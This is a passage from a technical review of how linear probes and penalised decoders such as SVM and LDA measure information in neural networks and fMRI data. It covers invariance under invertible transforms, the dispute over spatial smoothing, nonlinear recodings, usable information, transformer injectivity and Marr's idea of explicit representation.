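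Standardising does not undo mixing between coordinates, and it can help or hurt the readout. It gives a neuron that hardly fires, or a voxel that records only noise, the same spread as the most responsive one, so the penalty no longer limits its influence more than that of the others. This makes any information in quiet neurons easier to learn, but if those neurons are mostly noise, it gives the SVM more noise to fit.

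Whitening also removes the correlations. If a matrix W whitens the original data and W' whitens the data transformed by A, then W'A also whitens the original data. Any two matrices that whiten the same data differ only by a rotation or reflection, which does not change an SVM's predictions. An SVM trained on whitened data is therefore invariant under every invertible linear transform, provided the researcher recomputes the whitening matrix after each transform.

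Hochreiter and colleagues reach the same result by changing the SVM to minimise the sum of (w·xᵢ)² over the training examples instead of ‖w‖². This sum depends on the weights only through the scores, so it is the same for a readout and its twin. They prove that the new method is equivalent to whitening followed by an ordinary SVM when the matrix can be inverted. It did as well as or better than a standard SVM on their benchmark data sets.

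Another common step keeps only the leading principal components, whose directions depend on the units. In the two-neuron example, the best accuracy with one component is 74.0%, because that component mostly follows the noisy first neuron. If an amplifier first multiplies the second neuron's signal by ten, the leading component follows the second neuron instead, and the best accuracy is 84.3%.

A penalty discourages some readouts, but truncation removes them permanently. Yao and colleagues give an example from software for comparing networks. Canonical correlation analysis finds weighted sums of two representations that correlate as strongly as possible, and its results don't change under invertible transforms of either one. A popular variant, SVCCA, first drops the directions with the least variance, which breaks this invariance, and the later correlation step can't restore it.

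### Fewer examples than coordinates

It might seem that researchers should always use an invariant method. With plenty of data that is a reasonable position. With fewer examples than coordinates, full LDA has no inverse covariance to work with, and Hochreiter and colleagues explain why whitening fails too. It puts every training vector at right angles to all the others, after which some readout fits any labelling perfectly. It also stretches directions in which the data contain nothing but noise until they are as large as the rest. They recommend a compromise that minimises

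(1 − λ) Σ(w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

plus the charge for errors. With λ = 0 this is their invariant method, and with λ = 1 it is the ordinary SVM. Any λ above zero gives up some invariance in exchange for protection against fitting noise.

No method can avoid this trade-off. Suppose the training vectors are linearly independent and there are fewer of them than coordinates. For any two new inputs that are not weighted sums of the training vectors, some invertible matrix leaves every training vector unchanged and maps the first input to the second. A method that is invariant under all invertible matrices must therefore give the same prediction for all such inputs. In noisy recordings with many coordinates, that includes practically every new input.

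A readout trained on a few hundred examples with thousands of coordinates each can generalise only if its training rule is biased towards some directions, and an invertible transform can change which ones. Yao and colleagues cite a parallel result by Kornblith and others about measures of similarity between networks. If the representations have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, a measure that no invertible linear transform can change generally can't distinguish one network from another.

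The ordinary penalty is the same for all weight vectors of equal size, whatever their direction. In ridge regression and penalised logistic regression, it is exactly equivalent to a normal prior on the weights with the same variance in each coordinate. Transforming the representation by A changes the prior covariance of the weights in the original coordinates from a multiple of the identity to the same multiple of AᵀA, so a prior that is sensible in one set of coordinates may be badly wrong in another.

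### The dispute over blurred brain images

This distinction arose in a debate among brain-imaging researchers about what functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can detect. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges of particular orientations, and neighbours with the same preference form columns less than a millimetre wide. In 2005 Kamitani and Tong decoded the orientation of a striped pattern from voxels about 3 millimetres across. They suggested that each voxel contains slightly more neurons with some preferences than with others, and that a decoder can combine these small biases across many voxels. Others called this hyperacuity, because it would let fMRI detect structure finer than its voxels.

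Hans Op de Beeck challenged the idea in 2010. He smoothed the images with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped set of averaging weights, and found that SVM decoding did not get worse. Smoothing also made the patterns evoked by the same stimulus correlate more strongly. In his simulations, this happened with a preference map coarser than the voxels but not with independent biases in each voxel. He concluded that the decodable information came from the coarse map.

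Kamitani and Sawahata replied with the invertibility argument described earlier, which implies that an optimal classifier should be just as accurate after smoothing, wherever the information is located. They added that the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes is the same at corresponding points before and after smoothing, so smoothing does not make the classes overlap more. This extends the argument to nonlinear readouts.

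Kamitani and Sawahata also questioned the simulations. Correcting for small head movements before analysis involves interpolating between neighbouring voxels, which already blends their signals. When they added random shifts and this correction to the simulation, smoothing raised the correlations for the fine-grained map too. A higher correlation between responses to the same stimulus also doesn't show that different stimuli have become easier to tell apart, because correlations between responses to different stimuli can rise as well.

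They point out two of their argument's limits. Researchers often smooth data from the whole brain before selecting a region of interest. The smoothed voxels near the region's edge then contain signals from outside it, so the map from the region's original pattern to its smoothed pattern may not be invertible. Merging small voxels into larger ones is not invertible either. However, they warn against assuming that a large voxel must carry less information about fine structure. In a simple model with M randomly chosen neurons per voxel, the typical imbalance between two preferences and the noise both grow with √M, so one large voxel is as informative on average as one small voxel, although a region of fixed size contains fewer large voxels.

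The third limit is that an SVM has no tendency to find the twin, although Kamitani and Sawahata took the high accuracy at different levels of smoothing to suggest that the SVM was good at estimating its weights in both the original and the smoothed data. Gaussian smoothing multiplies each spatial pattern by a factor that depends on how finely it varies. With a kernel 5 mm wide at half its height, a ripple that repeats every 5 mm keeps about 3% of its amplitude, and one that repeats every 40 mm keeps about 95%. By the penalty formula, the SVM's penalty for using the fine ripple becomes about 1,200 times as large, while the penalty for using the coarse one grows by only about 12%. The signal and the noise in each ripple shrink together, so the fine ripple is as informative as before, but the penalty now strongly favours solutions that avoid it.

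Smoothing should therefore reduce an SVM's accuracy when fine patterns carry information that coarse ones lack. Researchers tested a linear SVM on decoding ocular dominance, the preference of columns in the visual cortex for one eye or the other. Average accuracy was lower after heavy smoothing, though the effect varied between people.

Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) explain in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* that smoothing affects some classifiers but not others. LDA with the full sample covariance undoes the smoothing when it whitens the data, so given enough numerical precision it performs identically on smoothed and unsmoothed data. LDA with a diagonal covariance and the linear SVM do not undo the smoothing, and their results mostly reflect the patterns that pass through the filter with the largest amplitude. Alink and colleagues used an SVM. They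 could hardly have used full LDA, because they had on average 1,126 voxels in V1 and only 16 patterns per comparison, eight for each orientation.

They scanned 18 people with 2 mm voxels. Some of the stimuli were uniform gratings and spirals, whose orientation is constant or changes smoothly across the image. Others were patchworks, made by swapping half of the tiles between two gratings or two spirals, so that the two images in a pair looked alike overall but had opposite orientations at every point. Before any filtering, the SVM's accuracy was 77% for gratings, 69% for spirals, 64% for grating patchworks and 62% for spiral patchworks, compared with 50% for guessing.

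Smoothing impaired decoding of the patchworks most. The SVM could no longer decode them reliably with a kernel of 12 mm or wider, while gratings and spirals remained decodable up to 24 mm. Alink and colleagues had excluded voxels outside the stimulated part of V1 from the averages, so signals from elsewhere can't explain the results. In exact arithmetic, this smoothing is invertible at any width, so the best linear readout of the patchworks was as good at 12 mm as with no smoothing, but the SVM no longer found a useful one.

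Filtering could also improve accuracy. Alink and colleagues isolated narrow bands of detail by subtracting a slightly more smoothed image from a less smoothed one. In the band around 5 mm, accuracy exceeded 80% for gratings and was about 70% for the other stimuli, as good as or better than with unfiltered images. A linear filter can't improve the best linear readout, so any gain beyond chance variation must come from making a good readout easier to learn. The filter suppressed patterns at other scales, which left less irrelevant variation in the SVM's input.

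Whether smoothing raises or lowers accuracy varies between studies and brain regions. Thompson, Correia and Cusack (*Vascular contributions to pattern analysis*, 2011) applied LDA with a shrunken covariance to scans of 11 people, smoothed with kernels of 4, 6 and 8 mm. Accuracy in distinguishing two tones in the auditory cortex fell significantly from 4 to 6 mm and again from 6 to 8 mm. The decline was weaker for two fingers in the motor cortex. For two orientations in V1, accuracy rose steadily with smoothing.

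Thompson and colleagues found this surprising, since orientation columns are much finer than the maps of tones and fingers. They suggest that V1's repeating columns may leave a coarse pattern across voxels, which smoothing strengthens relative to the fine detail. That fits the penalty formula, because a shrunken covariance favours large-amplitude patterns much as an SVM does. However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier, because the researchers smoothed the images before selecting small regions of interest, which let in signals from neighbouring tissue.

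Moderate smoothing, up to 2.2 mm, also improved the decoding of vowels and speakers from the auditory cortex in *The effect of spatial resolution* (2016), which used a stronger 7-tesla scanner. The paper suggests that smoothing reduced noise. A linear readout can already average neighbouring voxels through its own weights, so smoothing can't have made better readouts available. It supplies the averages in advance, which leaves the decoder less to learn from a small number of examples.

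Hendriks, Daniels and colleagues, a group that included Op de Beeck, returned to the question outside the visual cortex in *The Effect of Spatial Smoothing on Representational Similarity* (2017). They scanned eight people pressing buttons with four different fingers, and compared seven levels of smoothing from none to 15 mm. For each level they measured how much more strongly the patterns for the same finger correlated than the patterns for different fingers. Smoothing of one to four times the voxel width improved this measure slightly or considerably, depending on the region, and did not harm it in any. When they smoothed the data before selecting regions, the effect was statistically reliable only in the low-level auditory cortex.

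Hendriks and colleagues describe smoothing as removing fine detail, and they say that highly smoothed data in the 2010 results contained at least as much information as unsmoothed data. If the smoothing is invertible, the second statement is true however the correlations change. Correlations between patterns depend on the angles between them, and an invertible transform can change those angles freely. A rise in the correlation-based measure shows that patterns of large amplitude have become more consistent, which is useful to know if one plans to use correlations, but it does not show where the information is.

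Op de Beeck was right that decoding can survive heavy smoothing. With an SVM, this is also evidence that coarse patterns are enough for decoding, since after smoothing the SVM tends not to use anything else. Kamitani and Sawahata were right to reply that this is not evidence that the fine patterns are uninformative. But they went too far in concluding that decoding smoothed images is not an effective way to look for the source of the information. An SVM responds to amplitude, so its accuracy at different filter widths indicates the scales at which it can easily decode information.

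A more direct test is to remove patterns altogether. Alink and colleagues divided V1 into 36 patches and subtracted each patch's average from its voxels. No classifier can recover the averages from what remains. The SVM still decoded all the stimuli above chance, so differences between voxels within a patch must carry information about orientation. They could also decode gratings and spirals, but not patchworks, from only four averages, one for each quarter of the visual field. The coarse and fine scales therefore both contribute, at least for uniform stimuli. Alink and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether fMRI detects structure finer than a voxel.

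### What a penalised readout measures

Information affects a penalised readout's score only if some weighted sum can use it and the training rule finds that weighted sum from the examples it has. When the information lies in a direction of small amplitude, the training rule can fail to find such a weighted sum even though one exists.

The second condition matters less with more data, because a researcher can use a weaker penalty, which reduces the influence of the coordinates. In the two-neuron example with the second coordinate shrunk tenfold, LDA is 71.0% accurate with λ = 0.1, 79.9% with λ = 0.01 and 86.6% with λ = 0.001. The last figure is almost the 86.8% that full LDA reaches in any coordinates.

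This convergence depends on the penalty becoming weaker relative to the data. Some objectives, including those of the grammaticality probes described earlier, average the loss over the examples and add α‖w‖². With α fixed, the penalty is as strong for a million examples as for a hundred, and the difference in results between two sets of coordinates never disappears. The usual SVM objective sums the loss instead of averaging it, so with fixed settings more data gradually outweigh the penalty.

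If a penalised probe does better on one layer or brain area than on another, a researcher can use two checks to investigate why. The first is to tune the penalty separately for each representation and repeat the comparison with increasing numbers of examples. If the gap closes, the information was linearly accessible in the weaker representation too, but the probe needed more data to learn it. The second is to repeat the analysis after whitening, if there are enough examples to estimate the covariance. If the gap vanishes after whitening, it came from the relative sizes of the directions. Those sizes might affect a downstream system that has its own noise, but they don't limit the best linear readout.

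## How one-to-one nonlinear transforms keep information but change what a linear readout finds

More data and a weaker penalty bring a trained readout closer to the best linear one, but neither helps if the best linear readout is poor because the property depends on a nonlinear combination of the coordinates. A one-to-one nonlinear transform can create or remove this problem without changing how much information the coordinates carry about the property.

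### What a one-to-one transform preserves

If a transform g never sends two different representations to the same point, anyone who has g(x) can in principle recover x. Knowing g(X) therefore leaves as much uncertainty about the property Y as knowing X does, so H(Y | g(X)) = H(Y | X), and the mutual information with Y is also the same. This holds even if g is nonlinear or discontinuous.

Linear accuracy is much easier to change. If three inputs lie on a straight line and the middle one has a different label from the outer two, no linear readout can classify all three correctly. A weighted sum rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along a line, so it can't be high in the middle and low at both ends, or the reverse. If g moves the middle point off the line through the other two, a linear readout can classify all three correctly.

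In two or more dimensions, affine transforms are the only one-to-one transforms of the whole space onto itself that keep every straight line straight, by a classical theorem of geometry. Any other one-to-one transform of the space onto itself changes the best linear accuracy on some data set, though it may leave it unchanged on others.

### The exclusive-or example

The two on-off units from the start of the report show how large the change can be. If we write their states, x₁ and x₂, as 1 for on and −1 for off, the label is the product x₁·x₂, which is 1 when the units agree and −1 when they differ. This function is exclusive-or, up to a swap of the two labels. We assume all four combinations of states are equally common.

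| Units that are on | Original vector (x₁, x₂) | Label x₁·x₂ | Recoded vector (x₁, x₁·x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| Only the first | (1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Only the second | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) |

Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and LDA's weights are zero. LDA therefore gives every input the same score and performs at chance. Other linear classifiers reach the 75% maximum given earlier. For example, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive only at (1, 1), so it misclassifies only (−1, −1).

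The last column replaces the second coordinate with the product x₁·x₂. The four vectors are still different, so the recoding is one-to-one on these inputs. Multiplying the two new coordinates recovers x₂, because x₁·(x₁·x₂) = x₁²·x₂ and x₁² is always 1. The mutual information with the label is one bit before and after, but a linear readout with weights (0, 1) and the nearest-mean rule now both classify every input correctly.

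The recoding makes x₂ harder to read out linearly. In the original vectors, x₂ was a coordinate, so a linear readout could recover it. In the recoded vectors, x₂ is the product of the two coordinates, and the best linear accuracy for it falls from 100% to 75%. A researcher would therefore conclude that the recoding had improved the representation if they tested only the product x₁·x₂, and worsened it if they tested only x₂. Adding a third dimension to keep all three numbers, (x₁, x₂, x₁·x₂), lets a linear readout recover any of them. The four points then lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, so a plane can separate the two classes under any of the 16 possible binary labellings.

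### Equal means and unequal variances

A single neuron can pose a similar problem. Suppose its response, measured relative to its average, is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but with variance 1 in the first class and 9 in the second. Large responses in either direction are evidence for the second class.

LDA is at chance again because the class means coincide. The best single threshold, at about 1.57, reaches 62.1% accuracy because it separates out the large positive responses but not the large negative ones. Squaring the response puts both on the same side, so a threshold on x² reaches 74.2%, the highest accuracy any rule can achieve.

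Squaring is not one-to-one because it loses the sign, but the sign is irrelevant to the class here, so no information about the class is lost. The map from x to (x, x²) is one-to-one and gives a linear readout the same 74.2% accuracy. It bends the line of responses into a parabola, and a straight cut across a parabola can separate its middle from both arms. A one-to-one nonlinear transform doesn't always change what a linear readout can do. In one dimension, an increasing function such as x³ keeps the responses in the same order, so the best threshold accuracy stays at 62.1%.

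Something similar occurs in trained networks. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that represents a token's position in concentric shells, using distance from the centre rather than direction.

### Processing cannot create information

The data processing inequality generalises the argument about one-to-one transforms. For any function f of the representation,

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

A function of X can merge distinct representations, which may lose information about Y, but it can't add any. If f is one-to-one, the inequality applies to both f and its inverse, so the two sides are equal.

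Processing can make a property linearly readable without adding information, as in the exclusive-or example, where no line could read the property before processing but a line reads it perfectly afterward. Mutual information places no limit on the decoding rule, so the rules for X already include those that begin by computing f. A linear readout of g(x) has the form w·g(x) + b, which is usually not a linear readout of x. Recoding therefore replaces one limited set of rules with another, and the new set may contain a better rule because the transform already performs part of the decoding.

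### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a measure. It starts from a predictive family V, the set of decoders that an observer is able to use. Each decoder f takes a representation x and assigns probabilities to the possible labels, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to label y. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the lowest average surprise that any decoder in the family can approach:

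H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for an observer who receives no representation and has to guess from how common the labels are. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Xu and colleagues require the decoder family V to include the option of ignoring the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictions of a continuous quantity with normal errors of fixed variance, it gives the amount of variance that linear regression explains. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) describes the measure with linear decoders as capturing how much of the information in a representation is linearly usable.

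Usable information depends on the full definition of the family V, including how scores become probabilities. In the exclusive-or example, if V is all logistic regressions, the usable information is zero, even though a line can be right 75% of the time. For any weights, the score multiplied by the correct label (1 or −1) averages zero over the four inputs, because the class means coincide. The logistic loss is convex, so its average can't be less than its value at zero, which is one bit. Compared with a score of zero, a line that gets three inputs right adds at least as much loss on the fourth as it removes on the other three. If V is instead all rules that draw a line and assign one probability to each side, the usable information is about 0.31 bits. After the recoding, both families give one bit.

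For logistic decoders with unrestricted weights, usable information is invariant under every invertible affine map. Each decoder of x has a twin that assigns the same probabilities from Ax + t, so the lowest average surprise is the same, and the term H_V(Y | ∅) doesn't involve the representation at all. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives the general form of this step. If g is the change of coordinates and f a probe, the twin is f applied after g⁻¹, and the result is invariant as long as the family always contains the twin. The family of linear decoders does not contain the twins it would need for the exclusive-or recoding. (Certain polynomial probes also form families that contain all their affine twins, a subject for the section on coordinates.)

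Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that for decoders of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. But their worked example for linear regression limits the total size of the weights. After an invertible linear transform, the weights needed to make the same predictions may exceed that limit, so the quantity with the guarantee is no longer invariant under all invertible matrices. A penalty on the weights involves the same trade-off.

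Restricting the decoder also affects comparisons between networks. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, pairing only models trained on the same data. They trained a linear map from the first layer's representation to the second's, and another in the reverse direction, and measured how well the receiving network could still classify images. Often one direction worked much better than the other, which they attribute to information that one of the layers had lost. But because the maps were linear, the experiment can't distinguish lost information from a one-to-one nonlinear recoding. Such a recoding can be nonlinear in both directions or in only one. For example, a linear map can recover x from (x, x²) but can't compute (x, x²) from x.

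### Encryption

Encryption is an extreme case of information that is present but unusable. Xu and colleagues use the example of RSA, a cipher whose encryption key can be public. With unlimited computing time, one can work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with any property of the message, such as its topic. But if V is a set of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted text contains almost no usable information. Decrypting the message increases the usable information, even though decryption is a one-to-one recoding.

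The exclusive-or example is also a simple cipher, in which x₁ is a secret key, x₂ is the encrypted bit, and the message is x₁·x₂. The two numbers together determine the message, but either one alone gives no information about it. Unlike with RSA, someone who has both numbers needs only one multiplication to recover the message.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, study such differences for observers with limited computing time. One-way permutations are one-to-one functions that are quick to compute but not to undo. In standard information theory, predicting the input and output of such a function takes the same number of bits in either order. Assuming that one-way permutations exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that predicting the output first takes more bits for any observer whose computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

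They also tested this with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The task used rule 30, which is a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells. Mathematicians believe it is hard to run backwards. The transformer reached the theoretical minimum loss when it predicted the row after eight updates from the starting row, but its loss stayed above that minimum when it predicted the starting row from the later one.

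### Networks that lose nothing

In 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues built i-RevNet, an image classifier in which every step before the final choice of category can be undone. It classified photographs about as well as comparable conventional networks, although many researchers had thought that good image classifiers had to discard information irrelevant to their task. The classes became easier to separate with a linear readout in deeper layers. Since those layers had discarded nothing, the improvement had to come from recoding the information.

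Reversible networks split the vector into two parts and add to one part a function of the other. Since the other part is unchanged, one can recompute the function and subtract it, however complicated the function is. Two such steps solve the exclusive-or problem. The first replaces x₁ with u = x₁ + x₂, and the second replaces x₂ with v = x₂ + 2|u|. When the units agree, v is 5 or 3, and when they differ, v is 1 or −1, so a threshold on v at 2 separates the classes. The original values can be recovered as x₂ = v − 2|u| and then x₁ = u − x₂. Unlike the product recoding, this transform is one-to-one on the whole plane, including points where x₁ is zero.

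Most language models don't have this structure. Their layers contain steps that can map different vectors to the same result, such as the normalisation that rescales each vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) concludes that these models are not strictly invertible, but can be invertible on the inputs they actually receive, which are sequences of tokens and far sparser than the set of all vectors.

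In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer (the type that generates text one token at a time) produces different vectors at the last token for any two different prompts. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length, smooth (real-analytic) components, random starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps.

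The proof considers the squared distance between the vectors for two prompts as a function of the network's weights. Because the network's components are real-analytic, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set, and they prove that gradient descent can't move a spread-out distribution of weights into it. Someone could still deliberately make two prompts share a vector, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

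They also looked for collisions in practice. Among 100,000 prompts, which form about five billion pairs, no two gave the same last-token vector in any of the six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collision among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

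The theorem is about real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. In 16-bit arithmetic, a vector of 4,096 entries holds at most 65,536 bits. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits to specify. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, so some of these prompts must share a vector, though perhaps only meaningless strings do. For short prompts, the experiments are good evidence that no information is lost.

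Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden vectors. Their algorithm, SIPIT, works through the prompt in order, trying candidate tokens until the model produces the vector observed at that position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. SIPIT requires the vectors at every position, not only the last, and it decodes by running the language model again for each guess, which is very different from applying a linear readout.

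### The dispute over how strong a probe should be

If a network's vectors identify the input, they contain all the information about every property of the input. Five years before that theorem, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew the consequence for probing. They began by asking what a probe should measure, and proposed the mutual information between the representation R and a linguistic property T, such as a word's part of speech. A probe q gives a lower bound:

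I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q(T | R) is the probe's average surprise at the correct labels. The better the probe predicts, the tighter the bound. It follows that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its complexity. To the objection that a complex probe may solve the task by itself, Pimentel and colleagues reply that, for mutual information, learning the task and revealing what the representation encodes are the same thing.

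They then used the same argument to criticize probing. BERT, a language model from 2018, computes a vector for each word of a sentence. If no two of these vectors are ever the same, BERT is one-to-one, and the data processing inequality implies that its vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A researcher therefore knows whether BERT encodes part of speech, in the sense of mutual information, before training any probe, and a perfect probe would measure only a fact about the language.

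I think this argument is valid, but that it counts more against using mutual information as the target than against probing. The experiments in the same paper support this view. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors determine the word, so they can't contain less information than fastText's. Yet when each estimate used the best of 50 neural-network probes, BERT's estimated information about part of speech was higher in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, so the probes must have failed to extract information that was there. Even the best probes were measuring how easy the information is to extract, a notion that Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge but leave for others to define.

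Usable information is one definition: fix the family of decoders in advance and accept that the answer is relative to it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead allow complex probes but charge for them. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can train a probe and send only corrections to its predictions, but then Bob needs the probe too. The total cost is

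description length = bits to describe the probe − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where the second part is the cost of the labels given the probe's predictions. A complex probe is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it costs to describe. Voita and Titov also use a version in which nobody sends the probe. Alice sends the labels in growing blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next. The total is short if the probe learns quickly from few examples.

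They tried this on ELMo, an earlier language model, and on a copy with random weights above its word-embedding layer. A probe for part of speech was 97.8% accurate on the first layer of the trained network and 95.7% on the random one, a small difference considering that the random layers had learned nothing. The description lengths were 209 and 273 kilobits, and with the block method 192 and 294. Description length was also steadier. Changing the random seed was enough to reverse which of two layers had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code. (Voita and Titov also compared real labels with arbitrary ones, using the control tasks discussed in a later section.)

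Description length is not generally invariant under invertible linear transforms. The number of bits needed to describe the probe depends on a prior over its weights, and a transform changes the weights required for a given readout, just as it changes the penalty in an SVM. A layer could therefore get a longer code only because its activations are small along the useful directions. Whether this is a defect depends on the question. The scale of the coordinates is relevant if the aim is to learn how much effort a particular learner would need.

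Pimentel himself revised the 2020 position in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021), which measures how much a representation helps an agent who starts with certain prior beliefs and has seen N labelled examples. For such an agent, processing can increase information, and a representation can make predictions worse. With very little data, BERT's large vectors made predictions worse because the agents overfitted. As N grows, the measure approaches usable information for the family of models the agent considers, which equals ordinary mutual information if that family contains the true relationship. The 2020 argument thus describes the limit of unlimited data and an unrestricted decoder, where all one-to-one representations are equivalent.

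### Unrestricted maps beyond probing

Some researchers hoped to avoid this dispute by intervening on networks instead of reading them out. In a method called causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm that a network might be using and look for the part of its hidden vector that plays the role of each variable. To test a match, they replace that part with its value from another input, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The relevant part may not be a set of individual coordinates, so they first recode the vector with a one-to-one map, usually a linear one, and undo the recoding after the replacement.

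In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any one-to-one function, every network matches every algorithm for the task it solves. The proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, that each layer keeps all inputs distinct, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Nikolaou and colleagues later established that trained language models meet the second assumption.

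A map that is proved to exist may be too complicated to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible networks to serve as maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly on held-out tests, although they couldn't do the task. With linear maps, only fully trained language models came close to a perfect match.

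The result on random networks is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good match shows what the network has learned. But it doesn't establish that linear maps are the right ones. Sutter and colleagues argue only that some assumption about how networks encode information is necessary, and that the field has no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Finzi and colleagues measure complexity relative to an observer with limited computing time. Among programs that run within the time limit, they find the one with the smallest sum of program length and average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The average number of encoding bits is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer. The sum resembles Voita and Titov's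 description length, but Finzi and colleagues keep the two terms separate and explicitly define the observer by its time limit.

In this theory, a one-to-one recoding matters only if undoing it takes a lot of computation. Otherwise, an observer with enough time to run the reverse program can undo it, and the total of the two terms rises by little more than the length of that program. By this standard the exclusive-or recoding changes almost nothing, since one multiplication undoes it, but a linear readout's accuracy is 75% on one version and 100% on the other. A linear readout is limited by the form of computation it can perform, and the next layer of a network or the next area of a brain can easily perform many of the nonlinear computations that it can't.

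## Why linear accessibility is taken as the mark of explicit information

Many neuroscientists call only the information that a weighted sum can use "explicit". This may seem odd if the next brain area or network layer can undo many nonlinear recodings by itself. The argument for this usage combines an old point about notation with a claim about what neurons can compute.

### Marr's numerals

The point about notation comes from Marr (1982), whose book *Vision* defines a representation as a formal system for making certain kinds of information explicit. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37 in decimal (3 × 10 + 7), 100101 in binary (32 + 4 + 1) or XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the reverse. For example, 1,024 in binary is a 1 followed by ten zeros, while 1,000 is 1111101000.

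Marr concluded that every notation leaves some information implicit, and that this information can be hard to recover. The choice of notation also affects what people can easily do with numbers. Multiplication is manageable in decimal or binary but very awkward in Roman numerals.

Translating between decimal and binary is a one-to-one recoding, so the example shows that form matters even when no information is lost, but not that the form that matters is linear. Marr was thinking of a person looking at digits, and what is easy for a person need not be easy for a weighted sum. A binary number is a power of 2 when exactly one of its digits is 1. For positive numbers a linear readout can check this, because the digits add up to 1 for a power of 2 and to at least 2 for anything else. Once zero is allowed, a linear readout can't check it, though a person finds it just as easy as before. The two-digit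 numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 are then the exclusive-or problem again, with 01 and 10 in one class and 00 and 11 in the other.

Getting from Marr's point to linear readouts therefore takes a further argument about what does the reading.

### What a downstream neuron can compute

To a first approximation, a neuron multiplies each input by the strength of its synapse, adds up the results, and fires if the total is high enough. A linear readout uses the same formula. In *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) reason that a linear decoder therefore indicates what a single neuron further along the pathway could extract. They define an explicit representation as one whose content biological neurons can decode in a single step.

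In 2007, DiCarlo and Cox proposed that the visual system recognizes objects by gradually untangling its responses to them. At the retina, the responses to all possible images of cats and all possible images of dogs form two tangled surfaces that no hyperplane can separate. On their account, successive visual areas untangle these surfaces until a hyperplane can separate them. A neuron can then distinguish cats from dogs by weighting and adding its inputs.

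The argument makes linear decoding more than a convenience, but real neurons differ from fitted decoders in several ways. One is that strong synapses may be costly. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, treat the weights of a decoder as synaptic strengths and give them a cost of the form

(a/M) Σ(w·xᵢ)² + b‖w‖²,

where M is the number of stimuli and a and b set the importance of the two terms. The first term is the energy that the readout neuron spends on its own activity. The second is the cost of building and maintaining strong synapses.

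The first term is the same for a readout and the corresponding readout after an invertible linear transform. The second term, the SVM's penalty, changes. This penalty is a technical choice for an experimenter, but it could be a physical limit for a neuron. If so, two populations that differ only by an invertible matrix may not be equally useful to the cells that receive their output.

A neuron also receives only some of the population's activity. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen require the downstream neuron to receive input from the entire code, while Kriegeskorte and Douglas require a sufficient portion of it. By Marr's figure, a brain averages about 10,000 connections per nerve cell, and a visual area can contain many millions of cells, so a neuron will rarely receive input from the entire code.

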